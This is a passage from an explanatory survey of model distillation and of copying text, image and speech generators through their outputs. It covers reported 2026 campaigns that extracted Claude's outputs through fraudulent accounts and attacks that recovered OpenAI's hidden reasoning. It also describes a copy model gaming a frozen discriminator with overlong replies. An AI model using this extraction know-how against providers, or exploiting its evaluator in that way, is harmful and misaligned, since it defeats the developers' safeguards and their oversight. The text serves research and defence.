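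- Sampled-token distillation uses only the token the student wrote. If that was B, the student receives a signal of −0.85. The average signal over many draws is −0.37, so it is correct on average but noisy.

*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes sampled-token distillation as the most common version. It requires only one number from the teacher per token. But a negative signal for one token does not show which other token would be better. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. It therefore raises a good token only slightly if the student gives it a very low probability, as with outcome B in the three-outcome example.

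For this reason, developers often train the student on the teacher's replies first, which reduces forward KL and teaches the student to produce more of what the teacher produces. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter student from that point. The accuracy figures are for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
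|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

The third column is relevant to missing outputs, because a student that had lost useful ways of solving problems might solve fewer of them in 64 attempts. The score rose instead, but the gain of 3.3 points is only one problem.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a similar experiment. A student trained on 400,000 teacher-written examples scored 60% on AIME'24, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the examples is included. This estimate is an extrapolation, since the company didn't do the additional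 training.

In another test, Thinking Machines Lab improved a base model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the improved model back into the original. The reverse KL fell almost to zero and the student reached the teacher's accuracy in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Training on 5,120 student replies to a single mathematics problem was enough to roughly match the teacher's accuracy. These conditions favoured copying because both models started from the same weights.

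Smaller models can benefit too. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 4 billion, and its mathematics accuracy rose from 11.7% to 30.1% in 250 training steps.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes full-vocabulary distillation from many specialist teachers into one model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek chose this approach because sampled-token estimates can be noisy and make training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 numbers per token for every teacher would take too much space, so the system stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

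When reverse KL is close to zero, the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means this, but training can go wrong before the divergence gets close to zero. Song and Zheng describe a method called MiniLLM, in which the reverse KL kept falling while the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless replies, unless training included two safeguards: mixing in text sampled partly from the teacher and correcting for length.

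The teacher can also be a poor guide to text it would never have written. In one mathematics study that Song and Zheng cite, the teacher finished solutions less accurately as the student's part grew longer. Most implementations also treat the preceding text as fixed, so the training signal for an early token ignores any problems it causes later. Thinking Machines Lab saw no improvement from taking later tokens into account, but Song and Zheng cite a constructed case where ignoring them prevents the student from correcting an early decision.

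### The teacher's score function for few-step image generators

A diffusion model can guide a student in a similar way without computing a density. Suppose the student turns noise z into an image x = G(z) in one or a few steps. To reduce the reverse KL, training should move x in the direction

∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)

which is the teacher's score function minus the student's. The student's score function has no usable formula, so developers train an auxiliary diffusion model on the student's images to estimate it. Distribution matching distillation, one method of this kind, repeats these steps:

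1. Generate an image with the student and add noise to it.
2. Evaluate the teacher's and the auxiliary model's score functions at the noisy image.
3. Adjust the student so that its image moves in the direction of the difference.
4. Update the auxiliary model on new images from the student.

Suppose the teacher's distribution is N(0, 4) and the student currently produces N(0, 1). At zero noise, the teacher's score function is −x/4 and the student's is −x, so the teacher's minus the student's is 0.75x. This difference pushes the student's outputs away from zero and increases their variance until it reaches 4, where the difference is zero. The teacher's score function alone would push every output towards zero, just as cross-entropy alone led to silence in the speech experiments. Subtracting the student's score function prevents this collapse, as the entropy term does in Parallel WaveNet.

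The added noise helps the student recover missing modes. In the earlier mixture centred at −3 and 3, suppose the student produces only the part at 3. Without noise, the two score functions at x = 3 differ by about 0.0000001, so training barely pushes the student towards the other part. With enough noise to bring the centres to −1 and 1, the difference at x = 1 is −0.24, which points towards the missing part. The student may still miss it if its network is too limited or the auxiliary model is inaccurate.

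This method compares only the distributions of the student's and teacher's images, so, unlike in progressive distillation, the student can turn a given noise vector into a different image than the teacher does.

### Which methods an outsider can use

| Method | What the original must provide | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching token probabilities on the original's replies | probabilities alongside its own text | outsiders, if the interface reports them |
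| Sampled-token on-policy distillation | the probability of each token in the copy's text | outsiders, if the interface evaluates text they supply |
| Top-k or full-vocabulary on-policy distillation | probabilities of many possible tokens at each position in the copy's text | holders of the weights |
| Parallel WaveNet and ClariNet | distributions for the copy's recordings, and gradients through the network | holders of the weights |
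| Matching the layers of a flow | internal values for each image | holders of the weights |
| Distillation with a score function | the score function at noisy versions of the copy's images | holders of the weights |

Anyone who downloads an openly released model has its weights. Thinking Machines Lab points out that any such language model can act as a teacher, because the method requires only its log-probabilities.

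How easily a closed language model can be copied depends on its interface. Thinking Machines Lab used about 77,000 prompts with four replies each, or 308,000 replies. Evaluating them would take 308,000 requests if the interface accepts a whole text at once, but about 300 million if the copyist has to query it one token at a time and each reply is 1,000 tokens long. If the interface then returns only a short list of likely tokens, the list may leave out the copy's mistakes, which most need correcting.

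The two models usually also need the same vocabulary, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* studies ways around this. If an interface reports probabilities only for the original's own replies, a copyist can still train the copy to match the reported probabilities at each position, not just the chosen token. This training reduces forward KL on the original's text but gives no guidance on the copy's mistakes.

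Image and speech services generally return only finished files, so a copyist cannot use methods that need the original model's gradients or score function. The copyist could instead train a diffusion model on those files and use its score function to train a faster student. The student would inherit the diffusion model's errors, and Song's Gaussian pancakes show that an efficient learner cannot always recover the original's scores from samples.

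*SODA* (2026) notes that distillation methods based on the teacher's token probabilities can't be used with services that return only text. Someone copying such a service can still have the copy write its own replies, but needs another way to judge them, such as a critic trained to distinguish them from the teacher's.

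## Copying text generators from text alone

Someone who receives only a language model's replies can still build a copy that computes its own probabilities. The usual method is sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016. The copyist collects the original's replies to many prompts and trains another language model to reproduce them. The copy gets no feedback from the original on its mistakes, and most recent research in this area looks for a substitute.

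### Maximum likelihood on the original's replies

Suppose the copyist sends prompts x₁, …, x_m and receives replies y₁, …, y_m. Training adjusts the copy q to minimize

−(1/m) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Training the copy on the original's replies is maximum likelihood estimation, so with many replies it minimizes the forward KL divergence from the original to the copy, averaged over the kinds of prompt the copyist sent.

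If the original answers a question "yes" in 70% of runs, the loss is lowest when the copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The copyist often has only one reply per prompt, which isn't enough to show the 70%. The copy has to estimate it from replies to similar prompts, so the estimate is poor if those prompts differ in a way that affects the answer.

The copy's probabilities approximate those of the deployed system, including the effect of its temperature setting. If the original uses hidden reasoning, a copy trained only on questions and answers estimates the total probability of each answer without listing the reasoning texts that could lead to it. But a copy that doesn't reason in steps may be unable to work out hard answers. For example, it could learn that the answer to a multiplication problem has ten digits but not what those digits are.

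Small errors also add up over a long reply. If the copy overestimates the log-probability of each token by 0.05 bits on average, its estimate for a 500-token reply is 25 bits too high, which overstates the reply's probability by a factor of about 34 million. The copy may still rank two similar replies correctly, because some of the errors cancel.

Rare replies are especially hard to copy accurately, because most never appear in the training text and forward KL barely penalizes errors in their probabilities. The copy still gives them some probability, but that probability comes mostly from similar prompts and earlier training.

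The training loss has no terms for kinds of prompt the copyist never sent. If the copyist collects only programming answers, the copy's probabilities for medical answers mainly reflect the model the copyist started from.

### No correction for the copy's own mistakes

In sequence-level distillation, all the training text comes from the original, so the copy is never trained to continue from its own errors, which can compound over a long reply. *SODA* adds that the copy is trained on good replies but not on examples of what to avoid. A good reply does not show which of the copy's own tendencies most need to change, although raising the probability of the original's reply lowers the total probability of all other replies, since probabilities sum to 1.

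Maximum likelihood would eventually correct these habits anyway, given unlimited replies to every prompt and a flexible enough copy, but real copyists have limited data and often use a smaller model than the original.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of superficial imitation in a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat trained by sequence-level distillation. This copy's replies shared more short word sequences with the original's than did the replies of a copy trained by the paper's own method, but they received lower ratings.

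### A discriminator as a substitute evaluator

On-policy distillation corrects the copy's own replies by looking up their probabilities under the original. Chi and colleagues replace those probabilities with a discriminator, in a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The copy and the discriminator first train on the original's replies for one pass through the data. Training then repeats these steps:

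1. The copy writes eight replies to a prompt that the original has already answered.
2. The discriminator, a second language model of the same size, assigns a number D to each reply.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the copy's replies more likely if their D is above the average of the eight, and less likely if it is below.
4. The discriminator trains to give the original's reply a higher D than the copy's replies.

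For one pair of replies, the discriminator's loss is

−log σ(D(original's reply) − D(copy's reply))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns the difference into a probability. If the two numbers are 2 and 1, the discriminator gives a probability of 0.73 to the correct answer about which reply came from the original, and its loss is 0.31.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible discriminator outputs

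D(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

This is the logarithm of a density ratio, as in a GAN, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the eight replies are compared. Averaged over the copy's own replies, the log-ratio is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. An ideal discriminator would therefore push the copy toward lower reverse KL, although the copyist never sees p. In practice, the discriminator is approximate, and training also rescales D separately for each prompt.

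A small experiment by Chi and colleagues fits this account. They used samples to fit a single bell-shaped distribution to an original with several peaks over ten possible outcomes. Sequence-level distillation spread the copy's probability across all ten outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the copy could match. A GAD copy may therefore write better replies but be worse at evaluating those of the original's replies that it no longer produces.

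### How close the copies came to GPT-5-Chat

Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained five smaller open models on them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then wrote its own reply to each of 500 held-out prompts and rated both its reply and the copy's from 1 to 10. The copy's score is its rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. If the copy is rated 8 and GPT-4o 9, the copy scores 47.1.

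| Model before copying | Before | After sequence-level distillation | After GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, and Chi and colleagues describe the largest copy as comparable to it. But that copy already scored 50.0 before it learned anything from GPT-5-Chat, so this test could hardly distinguish the two models even then. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each copy to report partly by its GPT-4o rating, which may have slightly inflated the copies' scores.

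Human raters compared GAD copies only with the same models before copying and after sequence-level distillation. In almost all of these comparisons, they preferred the GAD copy for more than half the prompts and the other model for fewer than 30%. They did not compare any of the copies with GPT-5-Chat.

GAD's advantage was clearer on prompts from other collections. On Dolly, a set of instructions written by people, sequence-level distillation lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's rating from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4, above GPT-5-Chat's 49.8.

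A copy with a higher rating is not necessarily more faithful to the original. On Dolly, GPT-5-Chat's replies averaged 149 tokens, compared with 151 for the sequence-level copy and 263 for the GAD copy, so the sequence-level copy was much closer to the original in length. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, which may explain part of GAD's higher rating.

The discriminator's accuracy tests resemblance more directly, because it would be 50% for a perfect copy. When Ma and colleagues later ran GAD on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the discriminator picked out GPT-5-Chat's reply in 89% of new pairs on average, even though judges rated the quality of the copy's replies almost as highly as GPT-5-Chat's.

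### Instabilities and the 2026 successors

The discriminator has to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the copy began exploiting its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Updating the discriminator throughout prevented this for thousands of steps. The two networks also need to start evenly matched. Without the discriminator's initial training, the 7-billion-parameter copy scored only 49.0, slightly below sequence-level distillation. Doubling the discriminator's size relative to the copy didn't help.

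Continual updates cause a different problem, which Ma and colleagues call a moving target. Suppose the copy used to invent facts but now mostly refuses to answer. A discriminator trained only on the latest replies gets few examples of invented facts, so it can become worse at recognizing them. If the copy starts inventing facts again, the discriminator may not penalize it.

Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The copy still learns only from its newest replies. Because of the older comparisons, D no longer estimates the ratio between the original and the current copy, but its estimates vary less. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% once, compared with six times under ordinary GAD.

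They also used three judges other than GPT-4o. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four sets of prompts:

| Judge | Before | Sequence-level | GAD | GAD with older comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

The pool helped according to every judge, but the advantage of ordinary GAD over sequence-level distillation ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. In Chi and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, the average advantage was about 1.65 points. GAD's benefit is therefore less certain than the first results suggested.

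Training can also be unstable because, for each prompt, the reinforcement learning subtracts the average of the eight D values and divides by their standard deviation. Three replies with D values of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 therefore produce the same training signal as three with values of 1, 2 and 3. When the values are this close, a tiny error in the discriminator can reverse the ranking.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the discriminator's loss encourages such bunching. Suppose the original's reply has D = 2 and two of the copy's replies average 0. The average loss is 0.127 if both are 0, but 0.181 if they are −1 and 1. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss by ignoring differences among the copy's replies, but the copy needs those differences to learn. In one GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation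 of D less than 0.15 times the overall one.

Their remedy adds a penalty unless the eight values are spread roughly like draws from a normal distribution, then enlarges the clearer differences before training the copy. This reduced the share of bunched groups to below 2%. They tested it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with two originals, GPT-5-Chat and Doubao-Seed-2.0, a ByteDance model that reasons before answering. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B preferred each model's reply to a reference answer on LMSYS prompts.

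| Model | Copying GPT-5-Chat | Copying Doubao-Seed-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Sequence-level copy | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| GAD copy | 25.1% | 42.2% |
| Copy trained with Cui and colleagues' method | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| The original itself | 53.2% | 82.5% |

The best copy came fairly close to GPT-5-Chat but remained far behind Doubao-Seed-2.0. Nearly matching one original on everyday prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would copy another.

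*SODA* does without a discriminator. Before training, the copy writes one reply to each prompt, and the copyist pairs it with the original's reply. After a short period of sequence-level distillation, which produces a reference model q_w, the copy learns to favour the original's reply y⁺ over its own earlier reply y⁻ by minimizing

−log σ(β log [q(y⁺ | x) / q_w(y⁺ | x)] − β log [q(y⁻ | x) / q_w(y⁻ | x)])

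The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference model. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the expression in brackets rises from zero to β log 4.

This method matched or exceeded GAD's published ratings in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 hours on eight processors, compared with about 40 for GAD. Using bad replies from a different model instead of the copy's own lowered the ratings by about a point, which suggests the method works partly by targeting the copy's own faults.

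Replacing the copy's initial replies with newer ones after 200 training steps lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's rating from 49.2 to 47.8. *SODA* attributes the drop to the smaller gap in quality between the original's replies and the improved copy's. Its method assumes that the original's reply is always better, and the paper warns that this may fail for copies with 72 billion parameters or more. Like Ma and colleagues' pool, the result suggests that keeping a record of old mistakes can be more useful than continually collecting new ones.

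### Asking the original for ratings

A copyist can also ask the original to rate the copy's replies in words or numbers. Cui and colleagues describe a method by Xiong and colleagues, on-policy verbal distillation (OVD), that does this repeatedly during training. A related method by Fang and colleagues builds a list of grading criteria for each prompt.

Cui and colleagues point out that OVD requires a large number of repeated queries. Rating eight replies to each of 200,000 prompts, in two passes through the data, would take 3.2 million ratings. GAD can reuse one set of 200,000 replies throughout.

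A rating measures how good the original judges a text to be, not how likely the original is to write it. The original might give 9 out of 10 to a clear explanation in a style it almost never uses, and 3 out of 10 to a mistake it often makes. A copy trained on these ratings would learn to write such explanations and avoid the mistake, so its answers would be better but it would be a less faithful copy. Ratings are therefore a better substitute for a human grader than for an evaluator in the sense of Kearns and colleagues.

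### What developers reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, and alternative answers to politically sensitive questions |
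| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents and tool use |

The grading requests resembled verbal ratings. According to Anthropic, they made Claude act as a reward model, which rates another model's answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. This explanation can be useful training text, but it may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

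MiniMax's campaign was still under way when Anthropic detected it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on observations by other companies.

Anthropic did not measure how much the three companies' models gained. It says the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't show this. Testing the claim would require comparing models trained with and without the collected text, which only the accused companies could easily do. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the 200,000 replies in Chi and colleagues' experiment, and MiniMax's is about 65 times as large, but these volumes are hard to interpret because a single programming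 task for an agent can take many exchanges.

Anthropic also says that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible for sequence-level distillation, because a copy trained only on the original's useful answers has few refusals to learn from. How the copy responds to a dangerous request then depends mostly on its other training.

The accusations are disputed. Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate when companies apply it to their own models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected such claims. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data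 for its model Inkling.

Developers have since concentrated on protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that reasoning texts can contain information missing from the final answer. A copyist who has both can train on each step as well as the result. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. These figures don't measure how good a copy attackers could train from the visible replies.

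In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new measures had reduced the data collected by copyists by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the underlying claim that copyists were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that its safety system wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use. It said Z.ai had tried to copy Claude's capabilities while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

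KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the 90 to 99% reduction in attacks is Anthropic's own measurement and that no independent auditor has confirmed it. The figure covers only Anthropic's platform, so it doesn't show whether copyists have given up or moved to other providers. If the count depends on recognizing extraction attempts, undetected ones would also make the reduction look larger than it is.

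Copyists can also buy text that someone else has collected. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have acquired conversation logs from legitimate accounts. The buyer can't choose the prompts and usually gets no hidden reasoning, but can still use the replies for sequence-level distillation without querying the original model.

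## Copying image and speech generators from their outputs

Commercial image and speech services usually return a finished file, so someone copying the model sees only samples, whatever type of model it is. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2*, for example, lists text and images as inputs and only images as output. Researchers have trained several open models on files like these, which made the models better at following instructions. The usual tests don't compare distributions, so researchers mostly don't know how closely the open models' distributions match those of the originals.

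### An autoregressive model that customers can only sample

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as an autoregressive model that produces text, audio and images. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator released in March 2025 as autoregressive too, unlike the earlier DALL·E diffusion models. OpenAI could therefore compute the probability of each piece of an image as the model generates it, as it does for text, but customers receive only the finished image.

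The generator may also include a diffusion stage. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer producing tokens and a diffusion step turning them into pixels. The words on the whiteboard came from the picture's prompt, so they are not a technical specification. But *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) found that a classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's images as made by diffusion, and infers that a diffusion component may do the final decoding.

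If they are right, the density of a finished image is

p(image) = Σ p(tokens) × p(image | tokens)

where the sum runs over every token sequence that could have led to the image. OpenAI could easily compute the first factor for the tokens it drew, but the whole sum would be impractical even for OpenAI.

Less is public about the later models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the architecture of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers training data and safeguards but not the architecture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason before producing the final image. In that mode, the probability of an image is a sum over everything the system might have found or planned first, as with a language model's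 hidden reasoning.

A copyist can ignore all of this and train on the images, but those images reflect the service's filters as well as its model. GPT-4o's image service could refuse a request, block a prompt or withhold a finished picture, and at launch it refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. If a filter withholds one in ten pictures for some request and the customer keeps trying until one arrives, each permitted picture is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as probable as under the model alone.

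Published examples can misrepresent a model's distribution when people select the best ones. OpenAI labels many of its launch pictures "Best of 8" and some "Best of ~16", meaning that someone chose them from several attempts. If only one attempt in five gave a good picture, 83% of sets of eight would still contain at least one. Someone who trains a model on such pictures therefore copies the selector's preferences as well as the original model.

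### Datasets made from GPT-4o's images

*ShareGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) each present a dataset of GPT-4o outputs and a model trained on it. *OpenGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a third dataset and the results of training several existing models on it.

| Dataset | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT-4o-Image | 91,000 | 45,000 images from text and 46,000 edits |
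| Echo-4o-Image | about 179,000 | 38,000 fantasy scenes, 73,000 images that combine several reference pictures, 68,000 images from detailed instructions |
| OpenGPT-4o-Image | 80,000 | about 40,000 images from text and 40,000 edits, in 51 kinds of task |

Larger collections include GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M, with about 1.5 million edits made using OpenAI's image model, and Apple's Pico-Banana-400K, with about 400,000 made using a Google model. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists training on synthetic data among the main drivers of recent progress in image generation.

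Ye and colleagues give two reasons to train on GPT-4o's pictures, though they acknowledge that real photographs are plentiful and usually better. First, photographs rarely show some things that users ask for, such as a train made of playing cards or exactly eight red apples. Second, photographs contain background objects that their captions leave out, which makes it harder for a model to learn which words go with which objects. GPT-4o tends to draw the requested objects against a plain background, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

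The copyist also chooses the prompts. Chen, Cai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write theirs. Gemini wrote some by combining attributes such as an object, a background and a style, with the objects drawn from 1,000 categories, and wrote others by describing real pictures. In describing their method, the researchers say they paired those descriptions with the real pictures, but elsewhere they say that GPT-4o made all 91,000 outputs, so it is unclear whether every training image came from GPT-4o.

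### Janus-4o

Chen, Cai and colleagues started from Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters. They converted each GPT-4o image into tokens with Janus-Pro's codec and trained the model to predict those tokens, given the prompt. This is maximum likelihood training, as in sequence-level distillation of text. The method doesn't require GPT-4o's own tokens, which the service never returns.

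Janus-Pro could not edit pictures, so the researchers also gave it the picture to be edited, both as tokens and as a summary of its content from an image-recognition network. During training, they randomly hid half of those tokens so that the model would not rely too much on the input picture. Three passes through the data took six hours on eight A800 processors.

The table compares the resulting model, Janus-4o, with Janus-Pro. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and DPG-Bench uses longer descriptions. Higher scores are better on both.

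| Test | Janus-Pro | Janus-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| two objects | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| counting | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| colours | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| position | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| right colour on each object | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 84.12 | 85.71 |

The overall GenEval gain depends on the baseline. The researchers measured Janus-Pro at 0.76 in their own run, but Chen, Bai and colleagues list it at 0.80, and Janus-4o did not improve on that score.

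The evidence for editing is stronger, because Janus-Pro could not edit images at all. Janus-4o's edits averaged 3.26 out of 5 on ImgEdit-Bench. Two open models, each trained on a million or more edits, both averaged 3.17. A single evaluator also compared pictures from Janus-4o and Janus-Pro for 52 text prompts taken from Twitter posts, and preferred Janus-4o's 27 times and Janus-Pro's 11 times, with 14 ties. None of these tests compared Janus-4o's pictures with GPT-4o's.

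### Copies from other families

Chen, Bai and colleagues trained five models with different designs. One of them, Harmon, uses a variant of autoregressive generation that fills in the masked parts of an image over several steps. The others use diffusion or flow matching, a closely related method that trains a network to predict the direction from noise towards an image.

| Model | GenEval before | GenEval after | ImgEdit-Bench before | ImgEdit-Bench after |
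|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 0.76 | 0.86 | | |
| UniWorld-V1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.26 | 3.86 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 3.39 | 3.82 |
| OmniGen | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.90 | 3.10 |
| MagicBrush | | | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.84 | | 4.20 | |

Every model improved, even though OpenAI describes the original as autoregressive and most of these models are not. Ye and colleagues likewise trained Echo-4o by flow matching, starting from an open model called Bagel, and report that their dataset also improved OmniGen2 and another open model, BLIP3-o. As with Hu and Pang's GAN copies, copying did not require knowing the original's design.

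The choice of prompts seems to matter as well as the number of images. When Chen, Bai and colleagues trained UniWorld-V1 on 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 of their examples, its average result rose each time, but only slightly from 30,000 to 40,000. UniWorld-V1 also did better when trained on their dataset than on ShareGPT-4o-Image, by 3.2% on ImgEdit-Bench and 1.2% on GenEval. The researchers attribute this to their dataset's wider range of tasks and more varied instructions. GenEval also tests some of those tasks, such as counting objects and placing one to the left of another, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar problems.

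### Copies that follow instructions better than the original

After training on GPT-4o's images, Harmon scored 0.86 on GenEval, above GPT-4o's 0.84. As with the text copies, a higher score does not mean a closer copy. Training raised Harmon's position score from 0.74, almost level with GPT-4o's 0.75, to 0.85, so on this measure it ended up further from GPT-4o than it began.

A copy can exceed its original in this way because the original's mistakes are scattered and its correct answers are consistent. Guidance then widens the difference. Janus-4o generates each token from adjusted logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities:

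guided logit = logit without prompt + 5 × (logit with prompt − logit without prompt)

Suppose a token has two options, one putting a cat to the left of a dog and the other to the right. Without a prompt, the copy gives each option a 50% probability. When the prompt specifies left, the copy has learned from the original's images to choose left 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Guidance raises those odds to the fifth power, giving 243 to 1, so the copy chooses left 99.6% of the time.

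By the same calculation, guidance also reduces variety. If the prompt is "a doctor" and the original draws a man 75% of the time, the guided copy draws a man 99.6% of the time. The first change would raise the copy's GenEval score, but this loss of variety would not affect it.

Dataset builders also correct the original's errors. GPT-4o sometimes draws three watches when the prompt asks for four. Ye and colleagues keep the picture and change the prompt to ask for three. This gives the copy a correct example of three watches but hides the original's mistake. If the original miscounts in a fifth of its pictures, a faithful copy should miscount just as often, but a copy trained on corrected prompts learns to count properly.

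In some examples, the original's output is the copy's input rather than its target. To teach models to insert an object from a reference picture, Chen, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o paint the object out of a finished picture from an existing dataset. They used GPT-4o's version as the input and the finished picture as the target. GPT-4o's edits help a model trained on these examples learn to insert objects, but the model does not learn GPT-4o's distribution.

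### Measuring whether a copy has the original's variety

Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that benchmark averages, FID and automatic measures of how well a picture matches its prompt are increasingly insufficient for judging image models. Their main concern is spatial and physical reasoning. Checking whether a copy is faithful requires still other tests, because any of the many pictures that suit a prompt can pass a benchmark, whether or not the original model would produce them.

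The newer benchmarks are harder but have the same limitation. Ye and colleagues point out that GenEval's object detector can reject a correct picture of a green hot dog because it associates hot dogs with other colours. Many models now score 0.8 to 0.9 on GenEval, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Their replacement, GenEval++, has 280 prompts that are more complicated, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepts a picture only if it meets every condition. Their Imagine-Bench has GPT-4.1 rate fantasy pictures for imagination, for whether the object is still recognizable, and for appearance. A copy that always drew the same excellent picture for a given prompt could do well on both.

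A measurement in the OpenAI addendum comes closer to what is needed. OpenAI reports generating 20 images for each of a set of vague prompts, such as "a doctor", and classifying the people in them. For prompts about one person, 79% of the people were men, and 46% of prompts produced at least one man and one woman.

Together, the two figures show that the distribution depends heavily on the prompt. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, about 99% of prompts would give a mixed set of 20 images. The actual figure is less than half that, so for many prompts GPT-4o must draw almost only men or almost only women. A copy could match the overall 79% share of men and still be wrong for most prompts. It also has little evidence of the distribution for each prompt, since these datasets generally contain one image per prompt.

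A tester could repeat OpenAI's measurement on the original and the copy with the same prompts. Twenty images per prompt would often be too few to catch rare features. If the original shows a feature in a tenth of its images, a set of 20 has a 12% chance of missing it, while a set of 100 has about a 0.003% chance. The tester also has to decide in advance which features to count, so they would not notice a gap in an unexpected feature.

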